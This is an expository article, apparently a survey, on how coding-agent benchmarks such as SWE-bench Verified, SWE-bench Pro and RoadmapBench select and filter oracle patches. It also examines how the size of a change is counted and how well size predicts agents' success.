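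Just and colleagues separated out the unrelated edits in Defects4J by hand, and automatic tools aren't yet accurate enough to replace that work. Zhu and colleagues' tool assigns changes to the right purpose with an average accuracy of 57%. For *AtomicCommitBench*, Lin, Zhou and Li (2026) merged each of 800 runs of consecutive commits from Python projects into one patch and asked agents to split it up again. Sorting by file doesn't work well, because in 35% of cases at least one file contains edits from different commits, and 60% of the original commits span two or more files. On a scale where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means the same grouping as the developers', the best agent scored 0.46. Lin and colleagues don't treat the developers' grouping as the only right answer, since one developer may keep a small clean-up with the fix that prompted it and another may not.

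Some edits can't be separated without breaking the program. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a patch with three edits. One adjusts how much the program logs, another replaces `local` with `sqlite` in the list of available storage systems, and the third changes the default storage system from `local` to `sqlite`. The logging edit can stand alone, but if either storage edit is applied without the other, the default isn't in the list and the program crashes when it starts. Jiang and colleagues used four existing methods to split patches from an AI agent. Depending on the method, between 21% and 37% of the resulting sequences contained at least one version that wouldn't run. Their own tool avoids this by merging pieces until every version runs.

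Benchmark builders may therefore have no reliable way to isolate the part of a patch that answers the request. The large collections keep the whole patch, including any clean-ups.

The historical patch isn't a perfect standard of quality either. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 47 of the original patches without knowing who had written them. They would have merged only about 68%, although their projects had merged all of them. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and standards may have changed since the original merge. On average, they rated the patches 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the disagreement was probably over details.

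### One solution among many

Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, compared agents' patches with oracle patches in five Python benchmarks. They used the 1,083 tasks, out of 2,487, that Claude Opus 4.6 resolved in the spring of 2026. For each task they counted the files, lines and functions that each patch changes, and took the logarithm of the ratio:

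$$\rho = \log_{10}\frac{\text{count in the agent's patch}}{\text{count in the oracle patch}}$$

A value of 0 means the agent and the developers edited the same number of files. If the agent edits four files and the developers edited two, the value is about 0.30. If the numbers are reversed, it is about −0.30.

In three of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, the median was close to 0. The agent's patches were larger than the reference in files, lines and functions on FeatBench, but smaller in all three on FeatureBench. Both benchmarks test whether agents can add features, so the difference comes at least partly from how their builders chose the reference patches.

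FeatBench includes only pull requests that modify existing functions without adding or deleting any. An agent can still write a new helper function, which tends to make its patch larger than the reference. Shayanfar and colleagues also note that FeatBench gives agents no implementation hints. FEA-Bench, where agent and reference patches are roughly the same size, supplies the names and descriptions of the functions to write. The two benchmarks differ in many other ways, so this doesn't establish that the hints explain the difference in patch size.

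FeatureBench starts from working code, deletes the lines that certain tests run, and asks the agent to restore the feature. The deleted code is the reference solution, and 33.8% of its lines are comments and docstrings (descriptions of functions within the code). An agent that restored every other line exactly would pass the tests with a patch about two-thirds the size of the reference, or −0.18 as a base-10 log ratio. Leaving out comments and docstrings can't fully explain why the agent also changed fewer files and functions. It may have found shorter solutions, or the tests may not cover everything the original code did.

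The username fix shows how little we can learn from a line count alone. An agent that followed Grosse's suggestion would change four lines, as many as the oracle patch, but the code in them would be different. An agent that added a comment above each pattern to explain the `\Z` would change six lines and do no harm. An agent that fixed only one of the patterns would change two lines and leave the fix incomplete.

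The scaffold also has a large effect on patch size. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that patches from Claude 3.5 averaged 22 lines in a scaffold with a fixed sequence of steps and 474 lines in OpenHands, which lets the model choose its own steps. The developers' patches averaged 38 lines. OpenHands also added about four new files per patch, so some of the extra lines may come from files that the agent created while working and never deleted.

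In Shayanfar and colleagues' data, 54% of Opus 4.6's successful runs edited between 0.8 and 1.25 times as many files as the oracle patch. Most successful runs by Alibaba's Qwen models, which used a different scaffold, edited more than twice as many files as the oracle patch. All of these patches passed the same kind of tests, so editing extra files doesn't by itself make a solution wrong, although it does give a reviewer more to read.

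Patches smaller than the oracle patch were more common among failed runs than among successful ones, so it is reasonable to inspect small patches first. But many accepted patches on FeatureBench were also small, so size alone isn't enough to reject a solution. Shayanfar and colleagues suggest that reviewers check why a patch differs from the oracle, since extra files may connect the new code to the rest of the project, and missing lines may be documentation or part of the feature that no test checks.

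## Which changes are thrown out, and what does that do to the benchmark?

The four-line Django username fix is small enough for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench that allows only single-file fixes, but too small for SWE-bench Pro, which excludes edits of ten lines or fewer. The two benchmarks are meant to test different things, and their rules about which changes to keep partly determine agents' results.

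Most benchmarks combine several kinds of filter:

| Filter | Reason for it | Work it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Project popularity | Popular projects tend to have better tests and more careful contributions | Small projects and private company code |
| Linked issue | It supplies a request written before the fix | Improvements that nobody asked for in public |
| Changed tests | They supply the grader | Untested fixes, documentation, most refactoring |
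| Change size | A minimum removes trivial edits, a maximum removes unwieldy ones | Quick fixes, or large features and restructuring |
| Number of files | A maximum keeps tasks self-contained, a minimum makes them less local | Changes that cross the project, or local repairs |
| Human screening | It catches vague requests and unfair tests | Work whose goal became clear only in discussion |
| Model results | They identify tasks that are too easy or impossible | Whatever the chosen model always or never solves |

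### Popularity, issues and tests

Builders usually measure popularity in GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow, but the minimum they set varies widely. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *daVinci-Env*, required five stars for OpenSWE, a collection of 45,320 Python tasks for training agents. *FormulaCode* (2026), a benchmark about making programs faster, has a minimum of 100 because its builders found that less popular projects often lacked the community needed for good pull requests. Ho and colleagues required 300. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RepoClean*, required more than 5,000 for a benchmark in which agents remove obsolete code.

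Choosing repositories by star count, whatever the threshold, leaves out private code, which is what most software engineers work on. For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) bought 18 private codebases from startups. OpenAI's GPT-5 resolved 15.7% of the tasks from these, compared with 25.9% of the public tasks under a tight limit on steps and cost. The gap may be because the private projects are harder to work in, or because the public ones were in the model's training data.

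Requiring a linked issue removes far more pull requests than most star thresholds do, as the SWE-rebench V2 funnel showed. *OriGent* (2026), which collects training tasks for agents that work on hardware designs, makes both the issue and existing tests optional. It uses a language model to remove pull requests that contain only documentation, routine maintenance, generated code or restructuring.

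The test requirement is also strict, and its details matter. *SIExBench* (2026), a benchmark of fixes for code that exposes sensitive information, breaks down the 129,156 pairs of versions that its rules on file types discarded. In 28.3% of them the developers changed source code but no test, and in 3.7% they changed only tests. In the other 68.0% they changed at least one file that wasn't source code. A developer who fixes a leak, adds a test and also updates the documentation would fall into that group, so the rule probably removes some of the most careful fixes.

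In RepoClean, Yuan and colleagues build each task by putting code that developers once deleted back into the current version of a project. They keep the task only if this makes at least one passing test file fail. The rule excludes obsolete code that breaks no tests, although removing such code is a large part of ordinary clean-up.

### Minimum and maximum sizes

Size limits are easy to apply, and they vary with the kind of work. *Breaking, Stale, or Missing?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds TEBench from Java projects. The benchmark gives an agent a code change and asks it to update the tests, so its limits apply to the changed test lines. *From Historical Patches to Repair Plans* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses past fixes as worked examples to guide an agent and sets a limit on files.

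| Collection | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | None | 1 file, 3 hunks |
| SWE-bench Pro | More than 10 lines, in several files | None given |
| TEBench | 5 changed test lines | 200 changed test lines |
| RepoClean | 100 lines, 10 functions | 600 lines, 200 functions |
| Li, Xu and colleagues' past fixes | None given | 3 source files |
| CppPerf | None | 20 files |
| OriGent | 20 lines | 2,000 lines, 50 files |
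| FormulaCode | None given | 500 files, 80,000 lines |

A hunk is one continuous block of edits in a diff, so the username fix has two.

According to the SWE-bench website, Lite was designed to make evaluation cheaper and faster, with a focus on self-contained bug fixes. It excludes tasks that create or delete files and tasks whose tests check error messages. The issue text had to have at least 40 words and no images, external links, or references to other issues, pull requests or particular commits. The 300 test tasks are a random sample of those that remained.

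These rules made the benchmark easier. In August 2024 the top agents scored 43% on Lite and 20% on the full set, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). OpenAI found little difference in scores between the full set and Lite among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the higher score on Lite seems to come from a larger share of easy tasks.

Deng and colleagues instead wanted larger changes. They counted 161 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that need a change of only one or two lines, and argued that industrial work often involves hundreds of lines in several files. The oracle patches in SWE-bench Pro average 107.4 lines in 4.1 files. A 2026 summary of *SWE-Bench Pro* gives 12 lines in a single file as typical of existing benchmarks. The rule against single-file changes can't have been absolute, since Deng and colleagues' breakdown of results includes single-file tasks.

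SWE-bench Pro's minimum change size made the benchmark harder, but only temporarily. In September 2025 the best model resolved 43.6% of its public tasks, and by autumn 2026 Claude Opus 5.5 had reportedly resolved 89.9%.

Shang and colleagues chose their limits by reading a sample of commits. Those with fewer than 5 changed test lines were consistently superficial, such as a tweak to a single check or an added comment. Those with more than 200 were typically large refactorings, where it was hard to tell which code change required which test change. Li, Xu and colleagues also wanted to avoid refactorings and limit the complexity of each example. Yuan and colleagues don't derive their limits this way, but say that the resulting patches, which average 257 deleted lines in 16 files, reflect clean-up work spread over many files.

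FormulaCode limits patch size for more practical reasons. It excludes patches that were too big for the build system or longer than the 64,000 tokens (word fragments) its builders' language model could read. This may be sensible, but it means the maximum task size depended on the builders' tools.

In most collections, the oracle patches are small even without an upper limit on size. *ArkEval* (2026), a benchmark of 502 repairs in ArkTS, a language for apps on Huawei devices, doesn't restrict itself to short patches, but 94% of its tasks change fewer than 300 lines. A minimum size can therefore remove many changes. OriGent's size rule removed nearly half of its pull requests, reducing them from 205,203 to 106,251, and the 20-line minimum was probably responsible for most of that reduction.

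A maximum patch size excludes many tangled commits, where an agent would have to guess at clean-ups nobody requested. But it also excludes large features, which require coordinating changes across many files. A minimum size removes typo fixes and small adjustments, along with hard-to-find bugs that take one line to fix. Instead of discarding an oversized or mixed patch, a builder could trim it. *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair* (2026), which trains agents to repair C and C++ code that won't compile, uses a language model to delete the unrelated lines from each developer's patch, then compiles the result. Compiling checks only that the shorter patch builds, so trimming is harder to do safely when the fix also has to behave correctly.

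### An invented example

In this made-up example, 1,000 merged pull requests pass through four filters, and the builders then set either a maximum or a minimum size. A small change has ten lines or fewer, and every new feature is larger than that.

| After this filter | Small bug fixes | Larger bug fixes | New features | Refactorings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 350 | 200 | 250 | 200 | 1,000 |
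| Popular project | 210 | 120 | 150 | 120 | 600 |
| Linked issue | 130 | 80 | 60 | 10 | 280 |
| Test that the fix makes pass | 80 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 180 |
| Human screening | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Option A: one file at most | 40 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Option B: more than 10 lines | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |

New features made up a quarter of the original work but an eighth of the 80 screened tasks. The builders required each task to have a test that goes from failing to passing, which eliminated refactorings because they aren't supposed to change what the program does.

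Suppose an agent resolves 90% of small bug fixes, 60% of larger ones and 40% of new features. It resolves 61 of the 80 screened tasks, or 76%. It scores 84% under option A and 53% under option B. On the 800 original changes that weren't refactorings, it would have scored 67%. The scores differ only because each set has a different mix of tasks. Every task in either benchmark is a real piece of work with a sound test.

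### What was left in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is the best-documented case of human screening. OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python, who had to pass a test on 50 tasks its engineers had labelled. Three of them reviewed each of 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks, rating from 0 to 3 how vague the request was and how likely the tests were to reject a correct solution. OpenAI removed a task if any reviewer gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale, or if it had another major problem.

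The reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague requests and 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both problems, and the filtering removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI says the process was probably overzealous, and a rough calculation supports this. If each of three reviewers wrongly flagged a sound task one time in five, independently of the others, about half of the sound tasks would be removed ($1 - 0.8^3 = 0.49$).

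That left about 540 tasks. OpenAI then took as many of the long tasks as it could and filled the remaining places at random, up to 500. The reviewers had also estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the project:

| Estimated time | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 196 | 39% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 259 | 52% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 8% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0.6% |

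These estimates may be too short. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by the research organisation METR, in which engineers took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four tasks from the fastest group.

Although OpenAI favoured long tasks in the last step, they are rarer in Verified than in the original set. About 22% of the 1,699 tasks, or roughly 377, were estimated to take over an hour. Only 12% of these (45 tasks) are in Verified, compared with about 37% of the shorter tasks. A longer task has more details that can be missing from the issue but required by the tests, so screening for clarity and fairness also removed a lot of difficult work, though nobody intended it to.

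The screening probably raised scores both by leaving an easier mix of tasks and by removing impossible ones. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the full set to 33.2% on Verified. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, as would happen if many of the removed tasks had been impossible.

The projects in Verified are also unevenly represented. The automatic filters had already raised Django's share from 18% of the pull requests to 37% of the SWE-bench tasks, and in Verified it reached 46%. Five projects (Django, SymPy, Sphinx, matplotlib and scikit-learn) supply over 80% of Verified, while the five smallest contributors supply about 8%. Bug fixes make up 87% of the tasks, feature requests 9% and refactorings 4%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

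A benchmark can avoid this concentration by capping the number of tasks from each project. Deng and colleagues took at most 100 from any project, so none can make up more than 14% of the 731 public tasks. OriGent had a similar problem with Zephyr, an operating system for small devices that accounted for 10,170 of its last 35,173 candidates, and set it aside for later.

Deng and colleagues also tried to make vague tasks usable. Their staff rewrote each request and added a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests call. GPT-5 resolved 25.9% of the public tasks with these additions and 8.4% without them. Much of the difference must come from tests that check details no agent could guess. Rewriting keeps tasks that Verified's reviewers would have thrown out, but the agent no longer has to work out what a vague request means, which programmers spend a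 good deal of their time doing.

Human screening is slow, so some builders use language models to screen candidates first. In SIExBench, each candidate received three model assessments, and people then checked every candidate flagged at least once. They confirmed 177 of the 313 candidates flagged three times, 22 of the 186 flagged twice, and 11 of the 441 flagged once. Checking only the candidates flagged three times would have meant two-thirds fewer checks but missed 16% of the confirmed defects.

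### Keeping the tasks that models fail

When agents solve nearly every task, a builder can make a benchmark harder by running a strong model and keeping only the tasks it fails. In the invented example, the agent fails 19 of the 80 screened tasks. It would score zero on a benchmark of those 19, because the builder kept only tasks it had failed.

If the agent tried again, it would probably solve a few of the 19, since some of its failures were bad luck. A second agent of equal ability would probably score above the first agent's zero, because the builder didn't select the tasks based on the second agent's failures. Such a benchmark therefore gives low scores without showing that the work is hard, and it is unfair to the model used to select the tasks.

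It also collects faulty tasks. If the tests reject correct solutions, every model fails, however good it is. Let $q$ be the share of faulty tasks in the pool and $p$ the model's success rate on sound ones, and assume that it fails all the faulty ones. The share of faulty tasks among its failures is then

$$\frac{q}{q + (1-q)(1-p)}$$

If 10% of the tasks are faulty, a model that solves half of the sound tasks will have 18% of its failures on faulty ones. For a model that solves 95% of the sound tasks, the share is 69%, so this method works less well as models improve.

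Two reviews of SWE-bench Verified found that faulty tasks are concentrated among those that models fail to solve. OpenAI examined the 138 tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 runs, and found material faults in 59.4% of them, mostly in the tests. A "hard" version of Verified made from those tasks would have consisted mainly of broken ones. In 2025 Brand and Denain looked at 40 of the 85 tasks that none of the top five agents had solved, and judged 14 (35%) to be invalid. They estimated that only 5% to 10% of the whole benchmark was invalid, but the faulty tasks in OpenAI's audit alone make up 16% of it.

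To select training data, Fu and colleagues ran GLM-4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, four times on each task and kept the tasks it solved once or twice. This removed tasks the model never solved, including many faulty ones, and trivial tasks, such as those where the issue names the file to change and the string to replace. About 9,000 of the 45,320 environments remained, and the sampling and selection cost $576,000.

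With only four attempts per task, luck still affects which tasks are selected. A task that the model solves half the time has a 63% chance of selection, but one it solves only 5% of the time still has a 19% chance. This does little harm in training data. In a test set, the same rule would keep GLM-4.7's score between 25% and 50% on the runs used for selection, whatever the tasks were like.

A builder who wants a harder test can instead keep every sound task and report results by difficulty. This is possible for SWE-bench Verified because OpenAI published its reviewers' estimates of how long each task would take. The hard group has only 45 tasks, so a single task changes an agent's score on that group by more than two percentage points.

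## How should the size of a change be counted, and does it predict difficulty?

Benchmark builders who set a minimum patch size assume that bigger changes are harder. This is true on average in nearly every dataset where someone has checked. But size can be measured in several ways, and large changes differ from small ones in many other respects that could also explain why agents fail on them.

### Ways to count

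The simplest measure is lines added plus lines deleted, which is four for the Django username fix. Other common measures are the number of files, functions or hunks a patch edits.

Some researchers combine the counts. *OmniCode* (2026), a benchmark in C++, Java and Python, scores each oracle patch as files plus hunks plus a tenth of the lines. The username fix, with one file, two hunks and four lines, scores 3.4. The weights are a judgement call. Ten more lines add as much to the score as one more file, which may be too much or too little depending on the file.

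These counts give little idea of where the edits are. Shayanfar and colleagues, who compared five Python benchmarks, therefore describe each oracle patch with a "Spread-Novelty-Centrality profile" of seven measures in three groups.

| Group | Measure | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | Normalised entropy | How evenly the changed lines are divided among the edited files |
| Spread | Directory coverage (radius) | Share of the project's directories that contain an edited file, directly or further down |
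| Novelty | Novelty | Added lines as a share of all changed lines |
| Centrality | Fan-in | Share of the project's import links that lead to the edited modules |
| Centrality | Fan-out | Share of the import links that start from them |
| Centrality | Churn | Share of the last 180 days' commits that touched any of the edited files |
| Centrality | Mass | The edited functions' share of the project's code, weighted by length and complexity |

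Entropy takes the most explaining. Let $n$ be the number of edited files and $p_k$ the share of the changed lines that are in file $k$. Then

$$H = \frac{p_1\log_2(1/p_1) + p_2\log_2(1/p_2) + \dots + p_n\log_2(1/p_n)}{\log_2 n}$$

and $H$ is 0 for a patch to a single file. Take a patch that changes 100 lines in two files. The denominator is 1, because $\log_2 2 = 1$. If 90 of the lines are in one file and 10 in the other,

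$$H = 0.9\log_2(1/0.9) + 0.1\log_2(1/0.1) = 0.137 + 0.332 \approx 0.47$$

If each file has 50 changed lines, the two terms are 0.5 each and $H = 1$. The second patch is spread more evenly, although both have the same number of lines and files.

Dividing by $\log_2 n$ keeps the result between 0 and 1 for any number of files, but a patch that edits ten files equally then scores the same as one that edits two equally. The score can also fall when a patch touches more files. If the 50/50 patch also changed one line in a third file, $H$ would fall from 1 to about 0.68. Entropy is therefore only useful alongside the file count.

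Directory coverage is easier to compute. The file with the username patterns, `django/contrib/auth/validators.py`, sits inside three nested directories. In a project with 1,500 directories (a made-up figure), the coverage would be 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The same fix in a project with half as many directories would have twice the coverage, so this measure depends on the repository as well as the change.

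The username fix has a novelty of 0.5, with two lines added and two deleted. Its fan-in, fan-out and mass are zero because they are measured only where a patch edits a function, and the patterns it changes are outside any function. Yet every Django site that uses the standard username check relies on those patterns.

The profile is good at showing that similarly described benchmarks contain different work. Shayanfar and colleagues found that every pair of the five benchmarks differs on at least two of the three groups. SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Gym Lite both consist mostly of bug fixes but differ on all three.

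### How the counts mislead

Patch sizes have a long tail, so the average is usually much larger than the typical value. If a benchmark has nine patches of 10 lines and one of 1,000, the median is 10 lines and the average is 109. A reader who saw only the average would overestimate the size of most of the changes.

Published comparisons sometimes mix medians and averages. *RoadmapBench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 115 tasks in which an agent has to implement what a project added between two releases. It compares its median of about 3,700 changed lines with SWE-bench Pro's average of 107. The typical SWE-bench Pro patch is probably smaller than that average, so the real gap is probably wider. The paper also lists about 33 lines for SWE-bench Verified, which matches the average for the full SWE-bench, whereas figures from Brand and Denain for groups of Verified tasks imply an average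 of about 13 lines, not counting the three longest tasks.

Generated code is a bigger problem. Some projects keep files in the repository that a program writes automatically, and one small edit to the source can change hundreds of them. Xu and colleagues attribute the high file counts of many of their Go and Rust tasks to generated code and macros. Two of their projects are at opposite extremes:

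| Project | Tasks | Median lines changed | Median files changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| thread-pool (C++) | 6 | 1,065 | 2 |
| Fyne (Go) | 5 | 20,339 | 876 |
| All 17 projects | 115 | 3,714 | 51 |

The median Fyne task changes 19 times as many lines as the median thread-pool task and 438 times as many files. Dividing median lines by median files gives about 23 lines per file for Fyne and over 500 for thread-pool. Rewriting most of a compact library is a different job from making small edits across hundreds of files, and neither line counts nor file counts measure how much of the change a person or an agent would have to think about.

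Work on graphical interfaces, which includes Fyne, doesn't seem especially hard for agents. Claude Opus 4.7 resolved 64.3% of the 14 tasks in that group, compared with 39.1% overall. It could have reached that rate without resolving any Fyne tasks, because the other two projects in the group supply nine of the 14. Even then, it would have resolved every task from Ratatui, whose median patch of 6,575 lines is also well above the benchmark's.

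The oracle patch can also be larger than the task requires. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) looked at 13 issues that developers had fixed by editing several files. In 12 of them, the scaffold Agentless passed the tests by editing only one file. Either the other files weren't needed, or the tests didn't check them.

### Do bigger changes have lower success rates?

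The oldest evidence is about difficulty for people. Brand and Denain compared the time estimates that OpenAI's reviewers gave for SWE-bench Verified with the size of the oracle patches. Fixes estimated at under 15 minutes average 5 changed lines, those estimated at 15 minutes to an hour average 14, and those estimated at one to four hours average 50. Patch size rises with estimated time, as one would expect, but the reviewers guessed these times, and if they could see the patch, its length may have influenced their guesses.

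RoadmapBench gives the clearest evidence that larger changes are harder for agents. Xu and colleagues grouped its tasks by files changed, lines changed and number of subtasks, and the resolved rate fell as each measure increased. Between the group with the fewest files changed and the group with the most, Claude Opus's rate fell from 48% to 19% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 43% to 8%. On tasks under 1,000 lines, both resolved about 41%. Gemini's rate fell sharply in the middle of the range while Claude's held up, and above 10,000 lines both resolved few tasks. On tasks with seven or more subtasks, Claude still resolved 15%, while Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, resolved none.

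Each model attempted each task once, and splitting 115 tasks into several groups leaves few in each. In a group of 25, chance alone would typically move a 40% resolved rate by about ten percentage points. The overall decline is too large and too consistent across models to be luck, but small differences between neighbouring groups mean little.

Other benchmarks show an effect in the same direction. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on a programming language for business-management software, reports that performance fell by more than 20 percentage points for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 when a task required changing more than one file.

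In *Kozuchi Agent* (2026), a small open-weight model attempted each task in SWE-bench Verified eight times, and a selection program submitted the patch that did best on the tests collected from all the runs. The agent resolved 81.7% of tasks when the submitted patch changed one to four lines, and 41.7% when it changed more than 100. Patch size was the paper's strongest single predictor of success, but its correlation with success was −0.197, so it accounts for roughly 4% of the variation in outcomes (the correlation squared). The paper measured the size of the agent's own patch, not the oracle patch. Some of the correlation may therefore arise because an agent that misunderstands a bug may write a lot of unnecessary code.

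Shayanfar and colleagues made the broadest comparison across agents, with 14,922 runs by six agents (combinations of model and scaffold) on 2,487 tasks. They divided each of the seven measures in their profile into up to six ranges and tested whether resolved and unresolved runs were distributed differently across them. All 42 pairs of measure and agent showed a statistically significant link. With this many runs, even a very weak link would be significant, so the strength of the link matters more.

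They report the association as Cramér's V, which is 0 when there is no association and 1 when one variable completely determines the other. It ranged from 0.14 to 0.35. If the tasks were split into equal low and high halves and an agent resolved half of all tasks, a V of 0.14 would correspond to a gap of 14 percentage points between the halves (57% against 43%), and 0.35 to a gap of 35 points. An association of this strength is useful for describing a benchmark but not for predicting whether an agent will solve a particular task.

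Entropy had the strongest link to difficulty for all six agents. Since it is zero for every single-file patch, much of this link may come from the difference between single-file and multi-file patches. Novelty followed a different pattern from the other measures. Resolved runs were more common at both extremes, where patches mostly add or mostly delete code, and unresolved runs were more common in the middle, where patches do both. This may be because adapting existing behaviour is harder than adding new behaviour alongside it.

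The seven measures don't include plain counts of lines or files, so the study doesn't show whether the profile predicts success better than a line count would.

### What a statistical model can and can't separate

With enough tasks, researchers can test many features together to see which ones help predict success. Al-Haque and Johnson (2026), in *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, did this with 45,769 tasks, each attempted several times (4.8 on average) by one agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B in the OpenHands scaffold. They computed 54 features of the oracle patch, the repository and the wording of the request, and trained a program to predict from these features whether at least one attempt would succeed.

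They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that the program scores a randomly chosen solved task higher than a randomly chosen unsolved one. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Features used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0.599 |
| Repository only | 0.839 |
| Oracle patch only | 0.846 |
| Oracle patch and repository | 0.861 |
| All | 0.863 |

The three most influential features were the number of lines deleted, the number of hunks, and the average number of unchanged lines between consecutive hunks. Higher values of each made failure more likely. Total lines, number of files and entropy don't appear in the ranking because Al-Haque and Johnson removed features that were largely predictable from the others. Their absence doesn't mean they are unrelated to difficulty.

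Patch size predicts difficulty with an AUC of 0.846, but repository features do almost as well without any information about the change. Combining the two adds little, probably because they carry overlapping information. The tasks come from 1,553 repositories, about 29 each, and the researchers split them at random into training and test sets, so most projects probably appear in both. File counts and directory depths can then identify a project, and the predictor may learn that its tasks tend to fail without learning why.

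The data also mixes tasks from SWE-smith, which are roughly four-fifths of the total and mostly artificially inserted bugs, with historical changes from SWE-rebench. If artificial bugs have both simpler patches and higher success rates, patch features will partly predict which collection a task came from. *Skill Issue* (2026) provides some support for this. Its agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, resolved almost all the SWE-smith tasks, compared with 53% of the tasks the researchers built from the histories of three projects.

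In *Kozuchi Agent*, patch size was no longer a significant predictor once the researchers adjusted for how hard other agents had found each task. Size may still matter. If large changes are harder for every agent, the other agents' results already include the effect of size, and adjusting for them removes it.

### What else changes with size

*Skill Issue* shows how much the project matters. The same agent worked on all three:

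| Project | Median lines | Median files | Tasks that edit one file | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| koog | 54 | 3 | 23% | 40% |
| ktor | 27 | 2 | 50% | 66% |
| kotest | 16 | 1 | 73% | 51% |

Koog has the largest changes and, as expected, the lowest resolved rate. But kotest's changes are smaller than ktor's on every measure, and the agent's resolved rate on them was 15 percentage points lower. Something else about kotest, perhaps unusual conventions or demanding tests, matters more here than the 11-line difference in size. If a benchmark draws its large changes mainly from a project like kotest, size will look more important than it is.

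Differences between programming languages also make it hard to tell whether patch size predicts difficulty. In *OmniCode*, C++ tasks have the largest patches by the combined score, followed by Java and then Python, and agents do worst on C++ and best on Python. The researchers take this as support for their measure. But the comparison covers only three languages, and C++ is harder to build and less forgiving of mistakes whatever the size of the patch.

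Larger changes also tend to involve a different kind of work. In *RealSWE*, oracle patches for feature requests average 187 lines in 5 files, compared with 82 lines in 3 files for bug fixes, and every model did worse on the features. Size could be the reason, but features also require design decisions that bug fixes don't. The pattern is similar within RoadmapBench tasks, where agents passed 64% of the subtasks that fix bugs and 36% of those that create new components, averaged over models.

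A larger change needs a longer description, with more chances to leave something out. The evidence on this is mixed. Al-Haque and Johnson found that features of the request's wording predicted little, but these features describe grammar, such as the number of pronouns or nested clauses, and don't show whether the request mentions everything the tests require. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* found that agents did best on the shortest issues, under about 150 tokens. Success fell as descriptions got longer, then rose again above 500 tokens, where issues often include error logs, code and explicit steps.

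A larger change usually has more tests, and under the pass rule an agent has to pass every one. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that none of 19 agents solved, all with oracle patches of at most ten lines in a single file, with 25 tasks of similar size that the agents always solved. The patches averaged 4.75 changed lines in the unsolved tasks and 3.76 in the solved ones. The unsolved tasks had about twice as many fail-to-pass tests (2.42 against 1.24), although this difference disappeared among the very smallest patches.

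One of the 12 is a bug in matplotlib. On high-resolution screens, the library doubles a figure's resolution internally. Saving the figure stored the doubled value, so each save and reload doubled it again, from 200 to 400 to 800. The developers fixed the bug in three lines, and OpenAI's reviewers had estimated that the fix would take less than 15 minutes. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that agents did not understand how the parts of the project fit together. The best agent found the right file in all 12 tasks and edited it in 10, but still failed.

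Faulty tasks are concentrated among those that models fail, so some of these 12 may have tests that reject correct fixes. The comparison shows that a short oracle patch doesn't guarantee an easy task, but it doesn't show that size is irrelevant in general, because all 37 patches are tiny.

Time limits also make large changes harder to complete. RoadmapBench allows two hours for every task, whether the developers' patch has 300 lines or 30,000. This may not matter much for weaker models, most of which gained little after their first 200 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 was still resolving more tasks beyond that point, so with a longer limit its success rate might have fallen less steeply as patches grew.

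### Harder, or just more of it?

Even if size causes failure, it could do so in two ways. Each part of a large task may be harder, because the agent loses track or the parts interfere with each other. Or the parts may be no harder, but the agent fails more often because it has to get all of them right. An agent that succeeds on each part 90% of the time, independently, would complete all parts of a ten-part task only about 35% of the time.

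A benchmark with partial credit can help distinguish these. In *SWE-Nexus*, Yu, Miao and colleagues (2026) run a project's test file, record which functions it uses, and delete the bodies of those functions. The agent has to rewrite them from a description. To make a larger task, the researchers combine the deletions for up to nine test files from the same version of a project. Every task has a limit of 200 turns and 110 minutes.

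The 600 tasks fall into three tiers by number of test files and size of the oracle patch. These are averages over 12 models in Claude Code, with one attempt each, and the fourth row is my own arithmetic's stand-in for a world where parts are equally hard:

| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 138 | 231 | 231 |
| Median test files | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Median lines in the oracle patch | 109.5 | 418 | 1,555 |
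| Resolved rate expected if all parts were equally hard and independent | 55.2% | 30% | 9% |
| Actual resolved rate | 55.2% | 20.4% | 7.4% |
| Completion score | 69.3% | 50.0% | 28.1% |

The expected rates are calculated from the easy-tier rate. If an agent gets two test files right 55.2% of the time, it should get four right in 0.552², or 30%, of cases, and eight right in 0.552⁴, or 9%. The actual rates are only slightly lower, so the all-or-nothing rule could account for most of the decline. The gap is larger for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.8. It resolved 80.4% of the easy tasks, which predicts 42% on the hard ones, but it resolved only 17.3% of those.

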